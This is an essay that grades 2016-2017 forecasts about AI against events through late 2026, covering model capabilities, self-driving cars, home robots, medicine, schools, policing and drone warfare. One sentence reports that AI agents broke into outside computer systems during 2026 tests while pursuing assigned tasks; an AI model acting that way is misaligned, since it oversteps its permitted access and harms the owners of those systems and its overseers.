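Until the 2010s many researchers built AI from explicit rules, logic, and planning, in which a program uses a model of the world to work out a sequence of actions. The 2016 panel described how deep learning had displaced these methods. It expected "a reemergence of some of the traditional forms of AI" as people recognized the "inevitable limitations" of end-to-end deep learning, in which one network learns every step from raw input to final output. The panel also advised young researchers not to reinvent existing methods.

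The second panel agreed and went further. Littman and the other members wrote that general methods were running into limits on computing, data and model size, and that "the recent dominance of deep learning may be coming to an end". They knew about GPT-3 when they wrote this. ChatGPT came out fourteen months later, and deep learning became even more dominant. The same AI100 report also included a correct prediction that few people were making so plainly: "Summarization and interactive chat technologies have great potential."

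The third AI100 panel, chaired by the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, titled its report *AI Goes Mainstream* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, *AI100*, 2026). According to Constantin, the panel concluded that scaling, or making models better by making them bigger, is hitting limits. But METR, an organisation that tests AI models, studied OpenAI's training record for *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) and calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The panel may be right that size alone brings less than it did, in which case better training methods are probably making up the difference, but OpenAI's figures do not show progress slowing.

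Theorem proving, in which a program follows formal rules of logic, is one clear case of an older method coming back. It was on the 2016 panel's list of displaced techniques, but mathematicians now use proof checkers such as Lean, which verify every step of an argument, to test what AI models write. This check is necessary because a long proof can look convincing and still contain a mistake, which is close to the reason the panel gave. However, neural networks find the proofs, and the logical program only accepts or rejects them.

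The claim partly held. Its deadline is 2030, and it will deserve a better grade if networks and explicit reasoning merge more fully by then. A harsher grader could say that it has already failed, since the panel seemed to expect a retreat from pure deep learning.

### Conversation, brain-inspired chips, goals and surprises

The 2016 panel saw language research moving towards systems "able to interact with people through dialog, not just react to stylized requests". This held, but it deserves moderate credit because the panel was describing work already under way. The panel also expected researchers to concentrate on "human-aware" systems, with a specific model of the people they dealt with. The second panel observed in 2021 that research on collaboration had not had the same flashy successes as other areas, partly because people are complicated. Fluent conversation eventually came mainly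 from models trained on general text.

The panel was more careful in its forecast for brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, chips. An ordinary computer moves data back and forth between its memory and a separate processor. Neuromorphic chips imitate networks of nerve cells, partly to save energy. The panel admitted that these chips had shown no big successes, but wrote that "it is possible that they will become commonplace" in the near future, perhaps as additions to ordinary computers. By the five-year deadline in 2021, they were still mostly research devices. Many phones did contain special circuits for neural networks by then, which a generous reader might count, but those circuits mostly do ordinary arithmetic very fast and do not copy the way nerve cells signal. The forecast can't be checked, because the panel said only that the outcome was possible, and nothing could prove that wrong.

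The panel was firmer about machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent". It wrote that nobody had built any and that nobody was likely to in the near future. The claim still held five years later, in September 2021.

The question is harder if "near future" means the whole period up to 2030. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem worked towards one goal for eleven days, which no software could do in 2016. But a researcher had set that goal, and the agents did not choose another afterwards. Even the agents that broke into outside computer systems during tests in 2026 were pursuing tasks that testers had given them.

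The panel also wrote that "AI does not 'deliver' a life-changing product as a bolt from the blue" and that the technology improves continually and incrementally. It based this on the history of the field, in which people get used to each advance and stop calling it AI, and it expected the pattern to continue.

People who followed the research could anticipate ChatGPT from GPT-2, GPT-3 and the training method that, early in 2022, made such models easier to talk to. For most of the public, though, ChatGPT came almost without warning, so the claim held for the technology but not for the product. Yet the same panel thought that self-driving cars might enter daily life "so suddenly as to surprise the public". The second panel withdrew that prediction in 2021 and predicted gradual roll-outs.

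### How capable the models had become by late 2026

Researchers measure capability with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, but high scores can be misleading. The second panel noted that language models had outscored people on some question-answering tests by exploiting accidental patterns in the questions, and that they did much worse on questions people naturally ask. Newer tests are designed to make such patterns harder to exploit.

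The ARC Prize foundation runs tests based on unfamiliar puzzles. In ARC-AGI-2, the player has to infer a rule from a few examples. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to explore small game-like worlds without instructions. The foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve all of these worlds when the test came out. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses real, paid freelance projects to measure how often an agent's work is at least as good as a professional's.

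| Test | Earlier score | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (best agent, October 2025) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The recent ARC scores come from two posts by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Anthropic published the freelance score in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% with the standard setup. The adapted setup may have let the model use its abilities properly, but the 30-point gap also suggests that some of the brittleness that worried CRS remains.

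Progress in mathematics has been even more striking. In 2021 the second AI100 panel reviewed a list of challenges that the computer scientist Raj Reddy had set for the field. Researchers had fully or largely solved several of them, including a champion chess machine and a translating telephone, but the panel listed mathematical discovery among those still open. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no fast algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods, unless fast algorithms also exist for a whole class of problems famous for being hard. Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then probably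 the most famous open problem in mathematics.

Stanford HAI's one-line summary of the third AI100 report, which appears beside its *Inside the AI Index* (2026), is that AI "has outrun both expectations and governance". The record of the first two panels supports at least the part about expectations.

### Whether today's models count as general AI

Allen and Chan accurately reported that most researchers thought general AI was several decades away. Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the combined answers gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task within 45 years. The same researchers expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT could do this in 2022.

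Whether the forecast has already failed depends on what "general" means. The 2016 panel wrote that human intelligence had no match for "sheer versatility", and quoted the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's examples, which included reasoning, using language, proving theorems, playing difficult games, summarising information, making art and music, and writing histories. A leading model in 2026 can do all of these, often well. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that this kind of breadth is what matters. They compared the models of the time to the first general-purpose electronic computers, which were slow and awkward but could in principle run any program.

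OpenAI's 2018 charter defined general AI by performance, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index falls short of that standard, and the index covers only work that a person can do remotely on a computer. The second AI100 panel thought that AI would probably stay very far from human abilities unless it was more tightly connected to the physical world. AI proofs of famous conjectures are evidence against "very far", though much of the world's work is still physical.

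Agüera y Arcas and Norvig have the better case on the word "general", since writers in 2016 used it mainly to contrast with systems that did one thing. But most researchers in 2017 had in mind AI that matches people across nearly all tasks, which no model does yet. Several decades from 2017 means the 2040s at least, so the claim cannot be settled yet, though it looks likely to fail. A score that rises from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months would not take decades to reach a professional's level, even if the last part were much slower. Under Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's broader definition, the claim has already failed.

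| Source | Wording | Reasoning style | Question type | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI100, 2016 | Each application "typically requires years of specialized research"; growth in "similarly targeted applications" | Trend extrapolation | Technical capability | Failed |
| AI100, 2016 | "a reemergence of some of the traditional forms of AI" | Expert consensus | Technical capability | Partly held |
| AI100, 2016 | Neuromorphic chips: "it is possible that they will become commonplace" | Expert consensus | Cost and spread | Not checkable |
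| AI100, 2016 | Machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" unlikely "in the near future" | Expert consensus | Technical capability | Held |
| AI100, 2016 | No life-changing product "as a bolt from the blue" | Historical analogy | Timing of adoption | Partly held |
| AI100, 2016 | Research shifting to systems "able to interact with people through dialog" | Trend extrapolation | Technical capability | Held |
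| Belfer Center, 2017 | "rapid progress for at least another decade" | Trend extrapolation | Technical capability | Held |
| Belfer Center, 2017 | Hardware the most vulnerable driver of progress (paraphrase) | Trend extrapolation | Cost and spread | Not checkable |
| Belfer Center, 2017 | General AI several decades away, in most researchers' view (paraphrase of a borrowed forecast) | Summary of existing literature | Technical capability | Not yet due |

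## Predictions about self-driving cars, home robots, health care and schools

The AI100 panel expected AI to reach city life as separate products, and expected self-driving cars to influence public opinion of them the most. Most of its forecasts run to 2030. A few have already come true, and although the others have four years left, the evidence leans for or against most of them.

### Self-driving cars

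The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence predicted that autonomous transportation "will soon be commonplace". If "soon" means five years, the deadline was September 2021, and the prediction failed. At that point, Americans could hail a driverless car only around Phoenix, Arizona, where Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, ran a small service.

One could argue that the panel was picturing 2030 and used "soon" loosely, in which case the later growth of robotaxis, or driverless taxis, also counts. Waymo's service reached 14 cities in early September 2026 when it added Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

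Waymo does not publish the size of its fleets, so national totals are partly guesswork. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) relays estimates by Bloomberg, and the figure in its title would mean a little over 900,000 trips a week. California's regulator has firmer numbers. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Federal travel surveys suggest that Californians make very roughly 100 million trips a day, so about one trip in 2,000 was in a Waymo. Robotaxis are common in San Francisco, but most American cities have none.

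The panel's premise that "cars will become better drivers than people" looks sounder than its timing. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, but outsiders can check the counts because companies must report such crashes to the federal government. The results apply only where Waymo chooses to drive.

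The panel also repeated a forecast that self-driving cars would be "widely adopted by 2020". Its source was a Business Insider article, which forecast in its headline that 10 million of them would be on the road by then. Business Insider was counting cars with some self-driving features, including those that needed an attentive driver, and carmakers had probably sold that many by 2020. The panel's rewording made the forecast less accurate, and it proved wrong. Ten million is less than 1% of the world's cars, and the panel had just explained the difference between Google's fully autonomous cars and Tesla's partly autonomous ones.

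Allen and Chan's Belfer report repeated a similar forecast that fully autonomous cars would be on sale by 2021. Carmakers were encouraging such hopes, and in August 2016 Ford had promised a car for ride services with no steering wheel or pedals by 2021. The best case for the forecast is the Honda Legend, which went on lease in Japan in March 2021 and could drive itself in slow motorway traffic. But Honda made only 100 of them, and the driver had to take over when traffic sped up, so this forecast failed too.

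### Traffic, parking and car ownership

In its overview, the panel expected self-driving vehicles to reshape cities as "traffic jams and parking challenges become obsolete". It was much more careful in the transport chapter, writing that the effect on total car use was "hard to predict" because empty vehicles might add to the miles driven while shared ones might reduce them.

So far, the prediction that self-driving cars would make traffic jams obsolete looks likely to fail. Hubbard reported that nearly half of the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger. At that rate, a robotaxi drives about two miles for every mile it carries someone, while a commuter driving alone drives one. Human ride-hailing drivers have the same problem. Henao and Marshall (2019), in *The impact of ride-hailing on vehicle miles traveled*, found that about 41% of a driver's miles in Denver were empty. The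 share may fall as more people use robotaxis and the next passenger is closer, but jams would become obsolete only if many strangers shared rides, which few people have wanted to do. Self-driving cars are more likely to ease parking, since a robotaxi can leave the city centre after dropping someone off.

The panel also thought that city-dwellers would "own fewer cars, live further from work" and spend their time differently. The share of American households without a car has stayed at eight or nine per cent since before 2016, according to Census Bureau surveys. Many people did move further from their jobs, but because of video calls. Akan and colleagues (2024), in *The New Geography of Labor Markets*, found that the average distance between American employees' homes and their employers rose from about 10 miles in 2019 to 27 miles in 2023. On outcomes alone, the prediction would earn half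 a point, but the panel's reason was wrong, and the part about car ownership looks more wrong than right.

### Trucks, drones and flying taxis

The panel predicted that drones, driverless trucks and robots able to climb a customer's front steps would help deliver online purchases. The drone prediction was correct, since Amazon and Walmart both deliver some orders by drone in parts of the United States. But it was easy to get right, because the panel did not say how many purchases would arrive by drone, and Amazon was already testing drones in 2016.

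The prediction about trucks looks more right than wrong. In spring 2025 the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in driverless trucks, although it soon put an observer back in the front seat at the truck maker's request. Motorways are simpler than city streets, but a loaded truck takes much longer to stop than a car, so its sensors have to see further. The prediction about stair-climbing delivery robots seems closer to failing. A few companies have demonstrated them, but wheeled robots that stop at the kerb make most robot deliveries.

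Although prototypes of passenger drones existed, the panel did not expect "flying quadcoptors to become a common means of transportation" by 2030. Companies such as Joby Aviation have since spent years working towards approval from aviation regulators, and even quick approval would leave little time to build enough aircraft and landing sites. The prediction will almost certainly hold, and it deserves some credit because investors have bet billions of dollars against it.

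### Robots at home and in factories

Robot vacuum cleaners were the only robots that many people had at home in 2016, and the panel admitted that earlier hopes for other uses "have not materialized". It thought this could change because cheap, safe robot arms had recently reached hundreds of laboratories and started new research on manipulation, meaning the handling of objects. It expected this research to be useful in the home "perhaps around 2025".

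The predicted date for home robots was close. In 2025 the Chinese company Roborock began selling a vacuum cleaner with a folding arm that could pick up a sock, though reviewers found it clumsy. *π0.5* (2025), from the start-up Physical Intelligence, showed a wheeled robot with two arms tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not seen in training. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot priced at $20,000. For chores that NEO had not learned, 1X planned to have an employee control it remotely.

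The claim partly held. The panel was describing research that would be "applicable" in the home, and on a generous reading it was by 2025. A stricter reader could object that no household had a robot that reliably did anything with its hands. The panel also qualified its date with "perhaps", which makes it hard to call the prediction wrong if the date was missed.

The panel also forecast that technical constraints and the high cost of reliable machinery would limit commercial robots to "narrowly defined applications for the foreseeable future". This leans towards "held", but less safely than it did two years ago. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, humanoids made by the company Figure spent much of 2025 loading metal parts for welding, a narrow task despite the robot's general shape. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid running its models had picked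 and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. If that rate applies to each part, a robot that handles one part a minute makes two or three mistakes an hour, and someone has to stand by to fix them.

Robots' software is now improving faster than their machinery. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. If one model can control many kinds of robot, software will no longer limit robots to narrow uses, and the forecast's accuracy will depend only on motors, hands and prices.

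### Health care

Doctors had long talked about an AI assistant, and the panel called the idea "a near cliché". It suggested that physicians, rather than matching symptoms to diseases in their heads, "could instead supervise this process" and judge the machine's output. The claim can't be checked because the panel wrote "could", but the idea is still worth comparing with what has happened.

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science*, which it summarised in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Its system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases it scored 80%, against 47%. Simulated patients don't give vague answers or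 leave out embarrassing facts, as real ones do. A real doctor would also call a specialist about a hard case, though the system had a large lead on the typical cases too.

Supervision works only if the supervisor can tell when the machine is wrong. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested this by giving 50 physicians written cases and letting half of them use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those with only the usual resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it seem to have ignored much of its good advice. This evidence supports the panel's prediction that combining human care with automated reasoning would be "a significant challenge".

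The panel's firmest medical forecasts were about radiology. It wrote that the next fifteen years would "probably not bring fully automated radiology". Informed people disagreed at the time, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said late in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists and have too few of them. Regulators have allowed some limited exceptions, such as a European system that signs off healthy chest X-rays by itself. The claim leans towards "held", and the panel deserves more credit for it than for most of its cautious predictions.

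It also predicted that image "triage" (sorting scans by urgency or risk) and second-level checking would probably make imaging faster and cheaper. The best evidence comes from Sweden's MASAI trial (Lång and colleagues, 2023), in which about 80,000 women had breast scans. For half of them, software scored each scan for risk, one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the rest. For the other half, two radiologists read every scan, as usual. The software cut the reading work by 44%, and the radiologists who used it found at least as many cancers. The evidence leans towards "held", though savings in a Swedish screening programme may not carry over to American hospitals, which usually have one radiologist read each scan.

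### Schools

The panel expected the use of "intelligent tutors and other AI technologies" to expand significantly, in class and at home. These tutors were programs that each taught one subject, such as algebra or circuits, and gave hints when a student got stuck. The panel thought schools had been slow to adopt them for lack of money and proof that the programs worked.

Neither obstacle stopped students from using ChatGPT, which was free and worked on their phones, so they did not need a school to buy anything. The Pew Research Center found that 26% of American teenagers had used it for schoolwork by late 2024, twice the share of a year earlier. The claim held, though the panel, which had discussed software to help grade essays, did not foresee software that would write them.

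Whether students learn more with an AI tutor depends on how the tutor behaves. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) found that students in a Harvard physics course who worked at home with a carefully designed AI tutor learned about twice as much as those in a well-taught class, and in less time. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested different kinds of help with mathematics practice on nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Students with a plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without one, but scored 17% lower on an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

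The panel also judged that computers were "not likely to fully replace human teaching in schools". This prediction will almost certainly hold, but few people would have disagreed with it. Schools also look after children while their parents work, which tutoring software doesn't do.

### Policing and entertainment

The panel wrote that the typical North American city "will rely heavily upon" AI for public safety by 2030. It named three technologies, and two of them, cameras and drones, are spreading. Flock Safety, which sells cameras that read number plates and search for vehicles by description, says that it works with more than 5,000 communities. Some police forces send a drone ahead of officers to emergency calls. The predictions for cameras and drones lean towards "held", though it is unclear how much use counts as "heavily".

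Predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them, has so far been more of a failure than a success. Los Angeles dropped its best-known program in 2020, and Santa Cruz, California, where the company behind it began, banned the practice. Sankin and Mattu (2023), in *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes*, checked 23,631 of the same company's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a crime that someone later reported. The panel had worried that such tools would target innocent people, and both that concern and the poor results helped to end their use. Police may still try again with better software.

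For entertainment, the panel expected that interaction with "robots and other entertainment systems will become dialogue-based" and gradually more human-like. In a Common Sense Media survey (2025), 72% of American teenagers said they had tried an AI companion, a chatbot that people talk to as they would to a friend. But most people still choose films with a remote control and play games with a controller, so the prediction seems to have partly held. The panel also predicted tools that would make it "even easier to produce high-quality content", such as music. This came true well before 2030, since anyone can now type a description and get a finished song or a short film. As with essays, though, the panel was imagining help for amateurs with a camera, and the new tools can make a film without one.

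### Why the panel was early on cars and late on conversation

Self-driving cars failed a desert race in 2004 but were driving on city streets by 2012. The panel called this progress "speedy and surprising". Having seen most forecasters underestimate it, the panel expected the progress to continue.

But the trend was in ordinary driving, and the hard part is the rare event. In April 2016, five months before the panel's report came out, Kalra and Paddock of RAND had worked out in *Driving to Safety* how hard it is even to measure. American drivers were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Suppose that a company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars kill no more often than that. They must drive so far without a death that cars only as safe as human drivers would have had a 5% chance of doing the same. If F is the human death rate per mile, the distance is:

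n = −ln(0.05) / F = 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Google's cars had driven 1.5 million miles when the panel wrote its report. The panel foresaw that crashes by self-driving cars would "attract more attention" than other crashes. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, which General Motors owned, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors stopped funding the service the next year.

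Companies can release a chatbot to millions of people while it still makes mistakes every day, because most of its mistakes do little harm and the user can often catch them. A chatbot also needs no new hardware. The panel assumed that each use would need its own system, so it did not expect physics tutoring, medical advice and companionship to arrive at the same time.

The panel was most accurate where it considered hardware. Grosz and Stone later wrote that progress in both transport and home robots depended on reliable hardware. Robots had no equivalent of the internet's text to learn from, and a kitchen robot has to touch things, while a car mostly has to avoid touching them. The members' experience may also have made the panel cautious about robots and hopeful about cars, though this is only a guess because the chapters carry no individual names. Rodney Brooks had co-founded iRobot, which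 made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and then started Rethink Robotics, which sold the kind of cheap, safe arm that the panel had in mind. He knew how hard it was to make money from robots, and Rethink closed in 2018. Astro Teller led X, the Google laboratory that was then developing its self-driving cars.

| Source | Wording | Reasoning style | Question type | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI100, 2016 | Autonomous transportation "will soon be commonplace" | Trend extrapolation | Timing of adoption | Failed |
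| AI100, 2016 | Self-driving cars "widely adopted by 2020" (borrowed forecast) | Summary of existing literature | Timing of adoption | Failed |
| Belfer Center, 2017 | Fully autonomous cars on sale by 2021 (paraphrase of a borrowed forecast) | Summary of existing literature | Timing of adoption | Failed |
| AI100, 2016 | "cars will become better drivers than people" | Trend extrapolation | Technical capability | Not yet due; leans towards held |
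| AI100, 2016 | "traffic jams and parking challenges become obsolete" | Expert consensus | Effect on society | Not yet due; leans towards failed |
| AI100, 2016 | City-dwellers will "own fewer cars" | Expert consensus | Effect on society | Not yet due; leans towards failed |
| AI100, 2016 | Delivery of online purchases by "flying drones" | Trend extrapolation | Timing of adoption | Held |
| AI100, 2016 | The same, by "self-driving trucks" | Trend extrapolation | Timing of adoption | Not yet due; leans towards held |
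| AI100, 2016 | The same, by robots that climb stairs (paraphrase) | Trend extrapolation | Technical capability | Not yet due; leans towards failed |
| AI100, 2016 | Flying quadcopters not "a common means of transportation" by 2030 | Expert consensus | Timing of adoption | Not yet due; leans towards held |
| AI100, 2016 | Manipulation research applicable in the home "perhaps around 2025" | Trend extrapolation | Technical capability | Partly held |
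| AI100, 2016 | Commercial robots limited to "narrowly defined applications" | Expert consensus | Cost and spread | Not yet due; leans towards held |
| AI100, 2016 | Physicians "could instead supervise this process" of diagnosis | Expert consensus | Effect on society | Not checkable |
| AI100, 2016 | "probably not bring fully automated radiology" | Expert consensus | Technical capability | Not yet due; leans towards held |
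| AI100, 2016 | Image triage and checking will make imaging faster and cheaper (paraphrase) | Expert consensus | Cost and spread | Not yet due; leans towards held |
| AI100, 2016 | Use of AI tutors "likely to expand significantly" | Trend extrapolation | Timing of adoption | Held |
| AI100, 2016 | Computers "not likely to fully replace human teaching in schools" | Expert consensus | Effect on society | Not yet due; leans towards held |
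| AI100, 2016 | Cities will "rely heavily" on AI cameras and drones for public safety | Trend extrapolation | Timing of adoption | Not yet due; leans towards held |
| AI100, 2016 | Cities will "rely heavily" on predictive policing | Trend extrapolation | Timing of adoption | Not yet due; leans towards failed |
| AI100, 2016 | Entertainment systems "will become dialogue-based" | Trend extrapolation | Technical capability | Not yet due; leans towards partly held |
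| AI100, 2016 | Tools to make it "even easier to produce high-quality content" | Trend extrapolation | Technical capability | Held |

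## Predictions about autonomous weapons, cheap drones and nuclear risk

The AI100 panel left weapons out, so the military predictions come from the Belfer Center, CRS, the NSCAI and RAND. Allen and Chan made most of them in the Belfer report. Their predictions about cheap drones have held up well, but most of their predictions about weapons that choose their own targets have not come true yet. Most of Ukraine's drones still need a pilot, and Ukraine has found enough pilots to fly them. In 2017 a small army seemed unlikely to manage that, so it was natural to expect cheap drones and autonomous targeting to arrive together.

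### How much a drone decides for itself

Once activated, a lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Few drones in Ukraine fit that definition. A pilot usually steers an FPV drone by radio all the way to its target. The radio link is weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone drops behind trees or comes close to the jammers protecting the target.

The Russian and Ukrainian armies now both get round jamming with cables or software. The cable is a glass fibre about as thin as a hair, which unwinds from a spool on the drone and carries the video and the pilot's commands. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* reports that a Ukrainian radio expert first documented Russian fibre-optic drones in March 2024, and that their usual range was 15 to 25 kilometres by January 2026. The cable can't be jammed, but it doesn't make the drone any more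 autonomous.

The software is called terminal guidance. The pilot clicks on a target, and the program finds the same patch of the picture in each new frame and steers the drone to keep it in the centre, even after the radio link fails. The Kyiv Independent compared this to the focus tracking in an ordinary camera. The software usually guides the drone for the last 100 to 1,000 metres.

| Kind of drone | Who chooses the target | Who steers at the end |
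|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled FPV drone | Pilot | Pilot |
| Fibre-optic FPV drone | Pilot | Pilot |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Pilot | Software |
| Long-range drone with preset coordinates | Planner, before launch | Autopilot |
| Lethal autonomous weapon | Software | Software |

Terminal guidance was rare until recently. Ukraine ordered nearly two million drones in 2024, but Kateryna Bondar of CSIS could confirm AI guidance in only 10,000 of them, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The newsletter Trench Art dates large-scale use of terminal guidance to 2025 on FPV drones and 2026 on mid-range fixed-wing drones. People still choose the targets in most cases. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) described military AI as still mainly "human-in-the-loop". In Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*,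 a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard called the existing technology "task-level autonomy". The developers of Russia's Tyuvik attack drones call them autonomous, but operators determine the targets, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

A few weapons can find and attack targets without human control after launch. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at radars that switch on. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 quadcopters programmed to attack without a link to an operator, though it did not establish that they had killed anyone.

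By late 2026 there were also signs in Ukraine that AI was helping drones find and choose targets. In October, Martyshchenko quoted a Ukrainian soldier in a Radio Svoboda report as saying that AI can spot a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not see. In November, *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) reported that AI had helped Russian drones pick their own targets. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) judged that a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones was plausible within a few years but had not arrived.

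### Cheap precision weapons

Allen and Chan expected robotic weapons to favour rich armies at first, then spread to poorer states and later to armed groups as prices fell. They were more hesitant about whether weak states and armed groups would gain a kind of long-range precision strike, writing that commercial technology such as delivery drones "may" provide it.

Falling prices did this on a scale that none of the six sources described. The Ukrainian government's 2025 plan implied a price of just under $600 per FPV drone, less than a hundredth of the price of an American Javelin anti-tank missile. Molloy puts Ukrainian production at about 5,000 drones a year in 2022 and 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, though the army was due to receive far fewer. Powers (2026) reports in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* that deliveries in 2026 were almost 3.7 times those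 in the same period of 2025.

The range of drones also grew. According to Molloy, Ukraine launched 110 long-range drones in January 2024 and 7,000 in March 2026. Between January and May 2026, Ukrainian strikes hit at least 15 Russian oil refineries. Russia has also escalated its attacks on Ukrainian cities by adding jet-powered drones (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026, *A war of drones*).

Drones now cause most of the casualties in the war in Ukraine. Molloy, who interviewed 38 soldiers, officials and engineers in Ukraine and Australia, cites an estimate of about 80%. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted 302,000 Russians killed or wounded by drones from January to 25 October 2026, roughly a thousand a day (*Ukraine’s drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties*, 2026). Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence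 minister, put drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95%.

These numbers come largely from Ukraine. Its units earn points for each verified hit and can exchange them for equipment, so they have a reason to record everything their drones do. Artillery crews rarely have such footage, so the drones' share may be somewhat too high. Even half that share would support Allen and Chan's prediction.

Armed groups have drones too. Hamas used small commercial drones to drop explosives on Israeli observation posts on 7 October 2023. In January 2024 a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. In July the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, flew a drone more than 2,000 kilometres to Tel Aviv, where it killed a man. The Houthis depend on Iranian designs and parts, so their ability to strike at long range is partly due to Iran.

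Allen and Chan's claim about small drones held up, but it deserves only moderate credit because the Islamic State group was already dropping grenades from drones when they wrote, and they used it as an example. Still, rich armies bought few defences against small drones over the next five years, which suggests that many of the people in charge did not believe the claim.

Allen and Chan also thought that terrorist groups would probably make increasing use of autonomous vehicles. This was only partly correct, because Houthi long-range drones fly themselves but to coordinates that someone entered before launch. A reader who takes "autonomous" to mean only self-navigating could call the prediction fully correct.

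A related prediction was that advances in AI would speed up the shift from manned to unmanned combat missions. The shift happened, but mostly because of cheap cameras, batteries and radio parts from the hobby market. AI began to contribute on a large scale only around 2025, so this prediction was also partly right.

### Swarms, robot armies and assassins

Allen and Chan's boldest military ideas were scenarios, which get a comparison with the world of 2026 but no grade.

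In one scenario, swarms of cheap drones make some costly platforms obsolete. Cheap drones have made expensive equipment harder to use. Molloy attributes 60 to 70% of Russian equipment losses to small drones, and Ukraine, with hardly any navy, used explosive boats and missiles to push much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of Sevastopol. But both armies still use tanks, and the United States is developing a new crewed fighter.

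The scenario partly matches events. Ukrainian and Russian drones rarely coordinate with one another as a swarm, and most have a pilot each. Defenders can also stop drones cheaply. A Patriot missile costs far more than a $35,000 Shahed, the Iranian-designed drone that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities, but an interceptor drone costs between $1,000 and $5,000. Ukraine was stopping 92% of Shahed-type drones in May 2026, according to Molloy.

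Another scenario had lethal autonomous weapons forming the bulk of military forces, which hasn't happened anywhere. It would match the war in Ukraine much better if it were about unmanned weapons in general, including those controlled by people. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* calls fully autonomous warfare an aspiration, with people still making the decisions to attack.

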